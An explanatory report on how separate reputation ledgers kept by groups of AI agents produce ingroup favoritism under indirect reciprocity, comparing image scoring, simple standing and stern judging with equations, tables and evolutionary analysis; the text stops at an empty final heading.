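# Separate reputation ledgers and ingroup favoritism between AI agents

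## What does favoritism between AI agents mean, and how do reputations govern help?

Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to help members of one's own group more often than outsiders. In theory, it can arise among AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over several steps, here in dealings with one another) simply because each group keeps its own record of how everyone has behaved, even if all the agents follow the same rules and ignore group membership. The strength of the favoritism depends on the rule that turns behavior into reputation. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, Nakamura and Masuda (2012) found that the gap between the probabilities of helping insiders and outsiders ranged from zero to nearly one half. Whether agents now in use show the full effect has to be measured.

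The question has some practical importance because AI agents have begun to do business with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economic layer in which agents transact too quickly and at too large a scale for humans to oversee directly. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). An agent in such a market will often meet agents it has never dealt with, so it may consult a reputation ledger, which records how another agent has behaved or how others have rated it.

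### The donation game

Suppose that two platforms, A and B, each host many agents. Sometimes an agent runs short of computing power or needs its code checked, so it asks another agent for help, either on its own platform or on the other one. Code checks are a realistic case, since *AgentReputation* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) lists debugging, patch writing and security audits among the jobs on today's decentralized agent marketplaces. Helping takes resources that the helper could have used for its own work, but the agent that asked gains more than the helper loses.

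Game theorists model this situation as the donation game, in which one agent, the donor, chooses whether to help another, the recipient. If the donor helps, it loses an amount c and the recipient gains a larger amount b. If c = 1 and b = 3, helping leaves the donor at −1 and the recipient at +3, a combined gain of 2. Refusing leaves both at 0, so the donor always does better by refusing in a single encounter. But if every donor refuses, nobody gains anything, whereas agents that all help one another each gain 2 for every time they give help once and receive it once.

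In the usual versions of the game, the same two players also never meet twice. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) ensures this by assuming an infinitely large population. Work on language-model agents, such as *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), also rules out repeat meetings. This removes the most familiar reason to help, that the other player may return the favor.

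The remaining mechanism is indirect reciprocity, in which third parties repay the help because helping earned the helper a good reputation. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, sum it up as "I help you and somebody else helps me." It depends on discriminators. A discriminator helps agents that its ledger lists as good and refuses the rest. In the models, discriminators usually compete with two simpler types, one that helps everybody and one that helps nobody.

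Among discriminators, an agent that declines to check a good agent's code saves 1, but the refusal goes into the ledger. As long as the bad mark stands, every donor that looks it up will refuse to help the agent, which loses 3 each time. This deters refusals only if donors consult the ledger often enough. Suppose a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good and helps. An agent that never helps then still collects b(1 − q) per round of giving and receiving, while the discriminators around it earn b − c. The discriminators earn more if q > c/b, a condition that Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, gives for the simplest model. With the numbers above, donors must know the reputation of more than one recipient in three.

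### Three rules for judging a donor

An assessment rule determines what counts as good conduct by giving the donor a good or bad reputation for an observed act. The table shows the donor's new reputation under the three rules that matter most here.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
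| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Image scoring is the simplest of these rules because it ignores the recipient. Sigmund points out that eBay's ratings worked much like this, since customers rated their trading partners and the score ignored the customers' own reputations.

Image scoring penalizes discriminators for refusing agents they are supposed to refuse. When a discriminator on platform A turns down an agent with a record of refusing others, the discriminator becomes bad as well. The next donor then refuses it and becomes bad in turn. Agents that help everyone avoid this problem and can spread among the discriminators. Once they are common, agents that help nobody can exploit them. Nowak and Sigmund describe simulations in which bursts of refusal follow a build-up of indiscriminate helpers in this way.

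Simple standing and stern judging repair the fault by treating the refusal of a bad recipient as justified. They differ in a single cell of the table. If an agent on A lends compute to an agent with a bad reputation, the loan counts as good under simple standing and bad under stern judging. An exhaustive search by Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight rules, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable when everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, note that simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight that use just the act and the recipient's reputation, without the donor's previous reputation.

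Both rules need more information from a ledger than image scoring does. When an agent refuses a code check, whoever judges the refusal must also know whether the agent that asked was in good standing at the time, which depends on its earlier encounters with other agents. The verdict on a donor can therefore depend on whose opinion of the recipient is used.

### Public, private and groupwise ledgers

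If reputations are public, the problem does not come up, because all agents consult one ledger. In Murase and Hilbe's example, if Alice considers Bob good, so do Carol, Dave and Eve. Under private assessment, each of them keeps a separate ledger, and Alice may rate Bob as good while Carol and Dave do not.

Private lists badly undermine stern judging. Sigmund reports simulations by Uchida in which even the smallest departure from full information left every entry, in the long run, as likely to be bad as good. A rough calculation shows why. Under stern judging, an observer gives a discriminator a good mark exactly when the two agree about the recipient, because the discriminator then either helps someone both rate as good or refuses someone both rate as bad. If h is the share of good entries across all the lists, and the two opinions are independent, they match with probability h² + (1 − h)².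 Once the lists have settled down, this must equal h, so h is either 1 or 1/2. If donors occasionally fail to deliver intended help, h = 1 is no longer a solution, which leaves only h = 1/2, where good and bad entries are equally common.

Simple standing holds up far better. The same reasoning gives h = 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the rate of failed deliveries, so with one failure in a hundred about 91% of entries are still good. (The opinions are not really unrelated, as Sigmund concedes, but they come close when each agent observes only a few of the others' dealings.)

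Groupwise sharing lies between the public and the private case. Each group keeps its own ledger on everybody, and all its members consult it. Platforms A and B, for example, each have entries on both platforms' agents. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) calls such communities "gossip groups" and suggests that they could arise because news travels fast among members or because each group has an institution that broadcasts its verdicts to them. A platform that runs a ratings service for its own agents looks more like the institution.

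In Nakamura and Masuda's model, each group has one observer. All the observers watch the same act and apply the same assessment rule, but each has a small probability μ of recording the opposite of what the rule prescribes. They make these errors independently, so when group A's observer gets an entry wrong, group B's observer has usually got it right, and nobody compares the two ledgers. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one observer per group and sets the error rate at 2%.

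The phrase "shared ledger" can refer to two of these arrangements. All agents everywhere may share one ledger, or the agents on each platform may share their own. Nobody could tell the difference from inside platform A, since every agent there finds the same entry for a given stranger in either case. The difference appears only when an agent from A and an agent from B look up the same stranger and find different entries. Even if anyone may read both ledgers, they are still separate for the purposes of the theory if A's agents act on one and B's agents act on the other.

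### Measuring favoritism, and what can cause it

Ingroup bias, written ρ, is the probability of helping a member of one's own group minus the probability of helping an outsider. It ranges from −1, where agents always help outsiders and never their own group, to 1, where they do the reverse. At 0, group makes no difference. Discriminators help exactly the agents their group's ledger lists as good. So for discriminators in group A, ρ is the share of A's agents listed as good in A's ledger minus the share of B's agents listed as good there.

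Suppose A's agents grant 99 of every 100 requests from their own platform and 50 of every 100 from B. Then ρ = 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Each refusal loses a joint gain of 2, so a request from B to A produces an average gain of 1 instead of a possible 2.

A positive ρ does not prove unfairness. B's agents might really be worse partners, more likely to refuse good agents or return careless code checks, which would give A's agents a sound reason to help them less. Nakamura and Masuda's model excludes this possibility by having the agents in every group follow the same rule. Among real agents, checking for unfairness requires comparing how members and outsiders are treated when their actual conduct was equally good. The ledger can't be used to judge that conduct, because the ledger itself may cause the gap.

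The same difficulty arises in hiring. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) distinguishes direct discrimination, where people treat someone differently because of the group itself, from systemic discrimination, where the group affects the records people rely on. In one of the paper's experiments, recruiters saw each worker's test result and gender and made a wage offer. Hiring managers then saw the recruiters' offers and made their own. The recruiters offered women less, although men and women had done equally well on the tasks. The managers treated men and women with the same recruiter's offer almost alike, but still offered women substantially less overall, mostly because the recruiters had offered them less.

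The usual audit, which shows a decision-maker two files that differ only in the group, cannot detect this. It would fail between platforms for the same reason. If a discriminator on platform A receives two requests, one from each platform, with identical entries in A's ledger, it treats them identically. The auditor then finds no bias, however large ρ is.

It is harder to tell how agents behaved in a live market than in the donation game, where the only thing to record is whether an agent helped. Real ratings also reflect competence. Chishti and Oyinloye warn that competence at one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another, and that verification ranges from quick automated checks to costly expert review. A gap in ratings between platforms could therefore come from differences in competence, tasks or verification.

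A gap that remains among equally well-behaved agents may have arisen in three ways. Agents may react to a visible label, such as the name of a group or developer. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found in experiments with language models that a bare group label typically shifted about 2 points out of 10 toward the agent's own group when giving points away left the giver worse off. Agents may also apply a double standard, as in Masuda's model, where refusing to help a good outsider can count as good while refusing to help a good member counts as bad. Or they may work from separate information because each group consults its own ledger, even though neither the rule for judging nor the rule for helping mentions the other agent's group.

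## How can one assessment rule produce favoritism when each group keeps its own ledger?

Favoritism appears in Nakamura and Masuda's model even though separate information is its only possible cause. A donor acts on its own group's ledger, so the observer who keeps that ledger almost always approves of the donor's action. An observer in another group judges the same action against a different ledger and, under stern judging, approves only if both ledgers give the recipient the same reputation. Recording errors slowly make the ledgers differ, and agents end up with better reputations in their own group's ledger than in other groups' ledgers.

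### The model

An infinitely large population consists of M groups of equal size, where M is at least 2. Agents meet in pairs and play the donation game many times. The donor and the recipient belong to the same group with probability θ (theta). If agents met without regard to group, θ would be 1/M, or one half for two groups. A larger θ means agents interact more often within their own group.

All the agents are discriminators. After each act, every group's observer records a new verdict on the donor. If the rule depends on the recipient's reputation, the observer looks it up in its own group's ledger. With probability μ (mu), the observer records the opposite verdict by mistake. The recipient's entry does not change. A ledger holds only the latest verdict on each agent, so an entry lasts until that agent next acts as a donor.

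The examples below use μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, so one verdict in a hundred is a slip and six requests in ten come from the donor's own platform.

Each agent has a home entry, on its own group's ledger, and an away entry on every other group's ledger. After enough games, the shares of good entries stop changing. The ingroup bias ρ is then the share of good home entries minus the share of good away entries.

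### Following one wrong entry

Suppose the ledgers of platforms A and B agree about everyone until B's observer makes a mistake. An agent, r, which may belong to either platform, has just helped a good agent. A's observer correctly lists r as good, but B's observer lists it as bad.

Now suppose r asks an agent on A to check some code. That agent finds r listed as good and helps. If r instead asks an agent on B, that agent finds r listed as bad and refuses. In each case, both observers watch and write a new entry for the agent r asked. The table shows what they write if neither makes a new mistake.

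| Rule | Agent on A helps r: entry on A | Agent on A helps r: entry on B | Agent on B refuses r: entry on A | Agent on B refuses r: entry on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Under image scoring the two ledgers match again, because neither observer takes r's reputation into account. Under simple standing they match if the donor helped and differ if it refused. Under stern judging they differ either way, and the donor is always listed as good in its own group's ledger and bad in the other group's. When B's observer lists the helper as bad, it is correctly applying the rule to a false entry about r.

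The disagreement then passes to the next agent. Suppose the rule is stern judging, and the helper on A, now good on A's ledger and bad on B's, needs help itself. If it asks an agent on B, that agent refuses. B's observer judges the refusal good because the agent refused is bad on B's ledger, while A's observer judges it bad because the same agent is good on A's. If the helper asks an agent on A instead, that agent helps and becomes good on A and bad on B. In both cases, another agent is now good on its own group's ledger and bad on the other's, although no one has made a mistake since the first one.

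The original false entry lasts only until r next acts as a donor, when both observers write a new entry for r. The new entries match if the ledgers agree about whoever asked r for help. Agents make as many requests as they receive, on average, so r will typically have asked for help about once before then. Under stern judging, each mismatch therefore causes one more on average before it disappears. This keeps the number of mismatches roughly constant, and new slips add to it. Under simple standing, a mismatch causes another only when it leads a donor to refuse, so chains of mismatches tend to be short.

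Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, identify the weakness of stern judging. When two observers disagree about a recipient, the rule makes them disagree about the donor too, whatever the donor does, and nothing in the rule corrects the mismatch.

Most rules other than stern judging can repair disagreements between ledgers. Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012), in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity*, examined all sixteen rules that judge a donor by its act and the recipient's reputation. Under twelve of them, at least one act is judged the same way whoever the recipient is, so observers who see it agree about the donor even if they disagree about the recipient. Helping is such an act under simple standing, which always judges it good. Stern judging has no such act, because whether helping or refusing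 is good depends on the recipient's reputation.

### Where the ledgers settle

The table gives Nakamura and Masuda's formulas for the shares of good entries once the ledgers have settled, with the values for μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6. Overall help is the probability that a donor helps, averaged over requests from members and outsiders.

| Rule | Good home entries | Good away entries | Ingroup bias ρ | Overall help |
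|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Simple standing | 1 − μ = 0.99 | about 1 − μ(1 + θ)/θ = 0.973 | about μ/θ = 0.017 | about 1 − μ/θ = 0.983 |
| Stern judging | 1 − μ = 0.99 | 1/2 | 1/2 − μ = 0.49 | (1 + θ)/2 − μθ = 0.794 |

(The running text of the paper has a plus sign before μθ in the last formula. The minus sign in its table of results is the right one, since 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.794.)

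Image scoring avoids favoritism, but donors refuse half of all requests, from members and outsiders alike. If g is the share of good entries, a discriminator helps with probability g. An observer, who errs with probability μ, lists the discriminator as good if it helped and the observer recorded this correctly, or if it refused and the observer made an error. So g = g(1 − μ) + (1 − g)μ, which gives g = 1/2 for any μ above zero.

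Under the other two rules, a discriminator's home entry is good unless its own observer makes an error, which happens one time in a hundred. The discriminator helps those its own ledger lists as good and refuses those it lists as bad. Both acts count as good under these rules, and its observer judges them using the same ledger.

Away entries are where the rules part. Take simple standing, and let y be the share of bad away entries. An agent can get one in three ways when errors are rare:

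- The other group's observer slips, with probability μ.
- The agent refuses a member of its own group that its own ledger wrongly lists as bad. This has probability θμ.
- The agent refuses an outsider that its own ledger lists as bad, with probability (1 − θ)y.

In the last two cases, the other group's ledger will nearly always list the refused agent as good, so its observer sees an unjustified refusal. Adding the cases gives y = μ + θμ + (1 − θ)y, so y = μ(1 + θ)/θ. Bad away entries lead to refusals, which lead to more bad away entries, but each round is 1 − θ times the size of the last. Dealings inside the group interrupt the chain because ledgers are nearly always right about their own members. Lowering θ from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the bias given by the formula from 0.017 to 0.05.

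Under stern judging, away entries are no more accurate than coin tosses. At any moment A's ledger lists half of B's agents as bad, although all of B's agents follow the same rule. The agents in that half change over time, because each agent's away entry changes with its own acts. An agent on B that logged its dealings with platform A would see about half its requests refused, and its own conduct would not explain which ones.

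Under stern judging, a lower θ reduces overall help because more requests come from outsiders, but it doesn't change the size of the bias. Overall help is about 0.94 if nine dealings in ten stay inside the group, and about 0.60 if only two in ten do. If agents meet at random, so that θ = 1/M, overall help falls from 0.745 with two groups to 0.549 with ten. The bias is 0.49 in all of these cases.

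This favoritism benefits no group. With c = 1 and b = 3 as before, each act of help produces a joint gain of 2. With one common ledger and the same rate of slips, the average joint gain per encounter is 1.98. Separate ledgers reduce it to 1.97 under simple standing and to 1.59 under stern judging. Agents on all platforms share the loss equally.

### Why stern judging ends at one half

Nakamura and Masuda get one half by solving equations for the home and away entries together. A shorter argument, worked out for this report, shows why the two ledgers lose all agreement and how long this takes.

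For any two ledgers, let x be the chance that they agree about a randomly chosen recipient. When a donor helps or refuses that recipient, an observer for each ledger judges the donor. Under stern judging, the two observers reach the same verdict if their ledgers agree about the recipient and opposite verdicts if they disagree, whichever action the donor took. Before accounting for slips, the chance that the two ledgers agree about the donor is therefore also x.

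Slips change this only when exactly one of the two observers makes one. The chance of that is e = 2μ(1 − μ), or 0.0198 when μ = 0.01. One slip turns a match into a mismatch, or a mismatch into a match. (Two slips cancel out.) The new chance of agreement is therefore

x′ = x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e = x(1 − 2e) + e.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives x′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(x − 1/2). Each time the agents act, the distance between x and one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so x approaches one half from any starting point, as long as e is above zero. At μ = 0.01 the factor is 0.9604, and the distance halves in about 17 acts per agent.

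The bias follows directly. A discriminator's home entry is good with probability 1 − μ. Its away entry is good if the ledgers agree about the recipient and the other observer doesn't slip, or if they disagree and it does, which has probability x(1 − μ) + (1 − x)μ. The difference between the two is

ρ = (1 − 2μ)(1 − x).

When x reaches one half, this equals 1/2 − μ, which is the published result. The formula also gives the bias before x gets there. The next table assumes that the two ledgers start in full agreement and that μ = 0.01.

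| Acts per agent so far | Chance that the ledgers agree | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0.49 |

More accurate observers reduce the bias permanently only if the assessment rule lets old mismatches die out. Under stern judging they don't die out, so greater accuracy only delays the bias. If observers err once in a thousand verdicts instead of once in a hundred, the bias takes about 173 acts per agent instead of 17 to get halfway to its final level, and that level is slightly higher, at 0.499. Under simple standing they do, and the bias is proportional to the error rate, so the same improvement reduces it from about 0.017 to 0.0017.

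If observers make no errors, e is zero and the formula becomes x′ = x. Ledgers that start in perfect agreement stay that way and produce no favoritism, but any initial disagreement persists on average. Oishi and colleagues studied this second case in a model where every player keeps a private list, sees every act and makes no errors. Each opinion starts as good with probability p and bad otherwise, independently of the others. Under stern judging, players who agree about one person gradually come to agree about everyone, and the population splits into two camps. Players consider everyone in their own camp good and everyone in the other camp bad, so they help only their own camp, which gives the maximum bias of 1.

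The relative sizes of the camps are p and 1 − p. At the start, two players agree about a given person if both think well of that person or neither does, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². At the end, they agree about everybody if they are in the same camp and about nobody if they are not, and the chance that they are in the same camp is also p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.7, both probabilities are 0.58. The average amount of agreement hasn't changed, but all of it is now within groups that didn't exist before. Of the sixteen rules, only stern judging has this effect on discriminators.

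Uchida and Sasaki proved that with errors, private lists end up half good and half bad, however rare the errors and missed acts are. Uchida's earlier simulations had shown the same result. In one simulated run, 100 players started with good opinions of everyone, saw 99% of acts and misjudged 1% of those they saw. After 50 acts in total, they still largely agreed about each player. After 5,000 acts, or 50 per player, the lists looked like random noise.

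Private lists and group ledgers therefore drift in the same way, but the effects differ. When each agent keeps its own list, no shared ledger protects anyone's reputation. A group ledger keeps reputations high among the agents who share it but does not protect them in other groups' ledgers, which creates the gap between how agents rate members and outsiders.

### Rules between simple standing and stern judging

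The two rules differ only in how they judge help given to a bad recipient, yet one produces a bias of 0.017 and the other 0.49. To study the cases in between, Nakamura and Masuda had observers apply stern judging with probability α and simple standing otherwise each time they judged a donor. At α = 0, observers never penalize help to a bad agent except by mistake, and at α = 1 they always do.

As α rises, the bias grows and overall help falls. More groups make both effects worse, while more dealings inside the group make them milder. The paper describes the change as gradual, but it is far from even. For two groups, μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, solving the paper's equations gives these values:

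| Probability α of using stern judging | Good away entries | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.974 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.801 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.49 |

(At α = 0 the bias is 0.016 rather than 0.017 because the simple formula μ/θ leaves out terms in μ².)

An observer that applies stern judging half the time thus produces less than a tenth of the full bias, and more than half of the bias appears between α = 0.9 and α = 1. This is because mismatches spread in chains. At these settings, each bad away entry leads to about 0.38 + 0.58α new ones before an observer overwrites it, which is 0.38 at α = 0, 0.67 at α = 0.5, 0.90 at α = 0.9 and 0.96 at α = 1. At α = 0.5, a chain shrinks by about a third at each step and soon ends. At α = 1, almost nothing stops it except further slips that happen to cancel earlier ones.

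Strong favoritism appears only under nearly pure stern judging. A rule that usually, but not always, lowers agents' reputations for helping those with bad reputations would still produce favoritism, but much less of it, at least when there are two groups and agents interact mostly within their own.

### How far the equations can be trusted

The exact version of the model is hard to solve because every agent has M entries at once, one per ledger, and the full equations track the probability of each possible combination. With ten groups, there are 1,024 combinations. Calculating a new away entry requires knowing how often the donor's ledger and the other observer's ledger both list the same recipient as good, both list it as bad, or differ.

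Nakamura and Masuda simplify this with a mean-field approximation: they treat the two entries as statistically independent and multiply their probabilities. If one ledger lists the recipient as good with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.5, they take the probability that both do to be 0.495. The entries could be correlated, however, because both come from judging the same act.

With two groups, the multiplication shortcut is correct. Every recipient belongs to one of the two groups, and its home entry is bad only if its own observer made a mistake, which is independent of the away entry.

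With three or more groups, the approximation counts too many disagreements between ledgers and so somewhat overstates the bias under simple standing. Suppose an agent on platform C refuses somebody whom only C's ledger lists as bad. Observers on A and B both see an unjustified refusal, and both list the agent as bad. The approximation leaves out this shared cause of agreement. The whole bias is only 0.017 at the settings used here, so the overstatement must be small.

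For stern judging, the main result doesn't depend on the approximation. The argument about x doesn't require the two ledgers to be independent, and it applies to any pair of ledgers, any number of groups and any θ.

Nakamura and Masuda also checked their equations by simulation. They divided 1,000 discriminators into two or ten equal groups and ran 100,000 rounds, with one donor acting per round. All ledgers started empty. Donors helped agents without an entry, and observers judged such acts by image scoring. The error rate was 0.01. Averaged over 100 runs for each setting, overall help and bias came close to the formulas under both simple standing and stern judging. The runs also look long enough, since after 100 acts per agent the bias under stern judging should have reached 0.48, close to its final value of 0.49.

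In further simulations, donors failed 1% or 10% of the time to deliver help they meant to give. The general pattern stayed the same, but these failures lowered overall help and made the bias a little smaller. A failed delivery to a good recipient counts as a refusal on every ledger, so the donor loses its good entry on its own group's ledger as well.

Kessinger and colleagues provide a more independent check because they found the same gap with a different model. In each round of their model, every agent plays every other agent, and each group then judges each agent by one act that the group picks at random. They calculated the following shares of good entries for two equal groups that use the same rule, with 2% judgment errors and 2% failed deliveries.

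| Rule | Good home entries | Good away entries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Stern judging | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The ranking is the same, and the bias under stern judging is about the same size. The gap under simple standing is larger than before, mostly because mistakes are more common. With μ = 0.02 and θ = 0.5, the formula μ/θ gives 0.04, and failed deliveries account for most of the rest of the gap. Later work treats the pattern as established. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), for instance, assumes that members of a group agree about reputations while different groups may not, and that help is therefore likely to be more common within groups than between them.

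All these figures describe ledgers after reputations have reached equilibrium. Nakamura and Masuda confirmed that their equations have only one stable outcome under each rule. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) proved in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* that reputations in undivided populations converge to a single equilibrium under five common rules, including the three compared here, whether assessment is public or private. Their proof doesn't cover group ledgers, but the formula for x shows that agreement between any two group ledgers must converge under stern judging.

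But convergence takes time. Models of indirect reciprocity generally assume that reputations settle before agents change their behavior. Morsky and colleagues note that this is reasonable if each agent has many interactions during its lifetime, but software agents may not last that long. If two platforms start with identical ledgers, use stern judging with a 1% error rate, and replace all their agents and clear the ledgers each time the agents have acted ten times each, the bias never exceeds about 0.16.

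## Does the favoritism persist when agents, rules and memberships can change?

So far, we have assumed that every agent is a discriminator, every group uses the same rule, and nobody changes groups. Evolutionary models drop these assumptions by letting agents copy whoever earns more. Among AI agents, developers' choices would have to take the place of this copying. A population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers who behave differently always earn less than the majority, so nobody copies them and they disappear.

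### Discriminators against helpers and defectors

Nakamura and Masuda asked whether discriminators can keep out unconditional helpers, who grant every request, and defectors, who grant none. The table shows how each type fares in a population of discriminators under stern judging. The values come from their equations, with ten groups, θ = 0.6, c = 1 and very rare errors.

| Type | Requests its own group grants | Requests outsiders grant | All its requests granted | Requests it grants | Payoff if b = 3 | Payoff if b = 1.5 |
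|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 100% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Unconditional helper | 80% | 52% | 69% | 100% | 1.07 | 0.03 |
| Defector | 20% | 48% | 31% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Away entries are close to 50/50 for every agent, so outsiders help a defector almost as often as they help a discriminator. Only the defector's own group reliably refuses to help it. Compared with a discriminator, a defector saves 0.8c and loses about 0.49b, so discriminators earn more only if b/c is above 1.64.

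With two groups, the limit drops to 1.43. Four in ten of the requests a defector refuses then come from members of the other group, whose ledger nearly always rates its own members correctly. That ledger records the refusals as bad, so outsiders grant only 30% of the defector's requests. With ten groups, a defector rarely refuses members of any one outside group.

Unconditional helpers do badly under stern judging because they lose their good reputation in their own group whenever they help someone that group's ledger lists as bad. They can invade only if agents interact with their own group less often than expected by chance and b/c is large.

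Under simple standing, helpers can invade a population of discriminators. A discriminator sometimes refuses an agent that only the discriminator's ledger lists as bad, and then loses its good entry elsewhere. Helpers avoid this because all help counts as good under simple standing. With two groups and μ = 0.01, helpers have good away entries 99% of the time and discriminators 97.3%, so outsiders grant helpers an extra 1.7% of requests. Helpers, in turn, grant the 1.7% of requests that discriminators refuse. Only a share 1 − θ of requests goes to outsiders, so helpers do better than discriminators if b(1 − θ) > c, which at θ = 0.6 means b/c above 2.5. Defectors can't invade as long as b exceeds c, since nearly everyone they refuse has a good reputation on every ledger. At θ = 0.6, discriminators therefore resist both strategies when b/c is between 1 and 2.5.

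With two groups, b = 3 and c = 1, the stronger favoritism is also more durable. Discriminators persist under stern judging, where their bias is 0.49. Under simple standing, the bias starts at only 0.017, and helpers can spread and dilute it. They would spread slowly, because their advantage is about 0.003 per round when everyone earns about 1.97.

The limit of 2.5 is exact for two groups when errors are rare. For more groups it is too low, because the mean-field approximation overestimates how often ledgers disagree. Tracing each error through ten ledgers gives a limit of about 3.35. Nakamura and Masuda found that when observers mix the two rules, both the lower and the upper limits on b/c rise as observers use stern judging more often.

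### When groups use different rules

Nakamura and Masuda also simulated populations in which some groups used stern judging and the rest used simple standing. As the number of stern-judging groups grew, helping declined and ingroup bias rose in both kinds of group. A platform that keeps simple standing can therefore become more biased when other platforms switch to stern judging.

Which rule earned more depended on the benefit of help, b. At b = 2, stern-judging groups always earned more, so groups that copy success would all end up using stern judging. At b = 6, they earned more only once they were numerous, so the outcome depends on which rule is common at the start. This was also true at b = 4 with 20 groups. At b = 4 with eight groups, stern judging earned less only when two or three groups used it, so either all eight groups would end up using it or only one or two would.

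Kessinger and colleagues let individual agents switch groups instead. An agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and may join that agent's group, adopting the group's ledger and rule. They studied two groups made up entirely of discriminators. If both groups use stern judging, or both use simple standing, the larger group grows because its members share their opinions with more of the population and so less often help agents who will not help them. It eventually absorbs everyone, which ends the favoritism because no outsiders are left.

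If the rules differ, a smaller group can sometimes take over. Let h₁ and h₂ be the shares of good entries that groups 1 and 2 give their own members. Let r₁ be the share of group 1's members whom group 2 lists as good, and r₂ the reverse. Starting from equal sizes, group 1 grows if

(b − c)(h₁ − h₂) + (b + c)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

The first term compares what the groups earn from dealings among their own members, and the second compares what they earn from each other. Each time group 2 helps group 1, group 1 gains b and group 2 loses c, so the difference between their earnings shifts by b + c in group 1's favor. A group that grows from one half can also take over from somewhat below one half.

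The next table applies the condition to a stern-judging group, using the paper's reputation figures with 2% judgment errors and 2% failed deliveries. One rival rule is shunning, under which any act toward a bad recipient counts as bad.

| Rival's rule | Stern group's view of itself (h₁) | Rival's view of itself (h₂) | Rival's view of stern group (r₁) | Stern group's view of rival (r₂) | Left side at b = 3, c = 1 |
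|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Image scoring | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shunning | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

When a stern-judging group competes with a simple-standing group, its whole advantage comes from dealings between the two. Both groups help their own members equally well, but the stern-judging group receives more help from its rival than it gives. Its harshness toward outsiders therefore both produces the favoritism and makes the group worth joining.

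The exception is shunning, which can beat stern judging when benefits are low. A stern-judging group helps shunners far more often than they help it, and at b = 2 this roughly cancels the stern-judging group's internal advantage. Kessinger and colleagues found that stern judging needs more than half the population to win at that benefit level. But defectors can invade as the shunning group grows, so a victory for shunning might not last. Among the leading eight norms, only one close relative of stern judging ever beat it, also at low benefits.

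These contests depend on errors, because if observers never made mistakes and deliveries never failed, discriminators would all help one another and every rule would earn the same. They also depend on whether newcomers adopt the group's opinions along with its rule. When Kessinger and colleagues let each member keep a private list, newcomers gained only the rule, and stern judging did poorly.

Jiang and colleagues extended the condition to payoffs that vary with a shared resource, such as a fish stock. Dealings between groups carry more weight when the resource is plentiful, and dealings within groups carry more when it is scarce.

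### More ledgers, less cooperation

Kessinger and colleagues found that dividing the population can destroy cooperation altogether when agents can't change groups, all groups use the same rule, and agents copy only each other's way of acting. For b = 2, c = 1 and the same 2% error rates, discriminators keep defectors out only if the average share of good entries exceeds 0.67. Under stern judging, the paper's formulas give a share of 0.96 for one group, 0.72 for two and 0.65 for three. (The paper's text has 0.93 for one group, which doesn't match its formula.) At this benefit, cooperation therefore survives with two ledgers but not with three.

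Nakamura and Masuda's condition leads to the same conclusion. If agents meet without regard to group, θ = 1/M and the condition simplifies to b/c > (M + 1)/2. This means b/c must exceed 1.5 for two groups, 2 for three, and 5.5 for ten. At b = 3 and c = 1, stern judging can support at most four separate ledgers.

Past that point, both the helping and the bias disappear, because defectors refuse to help members and outsiders alike. A ρ near zero can therefore mean that cooperation has collapsed.

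Division into groups affects simple standing much less. The average share of good entries stays above 0.83 however many groups there are, so defectors can't invade. Unconditional helpers can invade, and with five groups Kessinger and colleagues found a stable mix of these helpers and discriminators.

Even where discriminators are stable, they may never become common. A few discriminators among defectors give help and get none back. With one common ledger and b = 2, discriminators displace defectors only if they start as more than about 53% of the population. Dividing the ledger raises this threshold under stern judging and simple standing.

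In Jiang and colleagues' model, discriminators took over from any initial mix under both stern judging and simple standing. Help replenishes a shared resource, and refusals deplete it. When the resource runs low, helping becomes worthwhile for its own sake, which lets discriminators begin to spread. The model's population has one common ledger, so the result leaves open whether such feedback would also let discriminators take over in a population with many.

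### Keeping to one's own group

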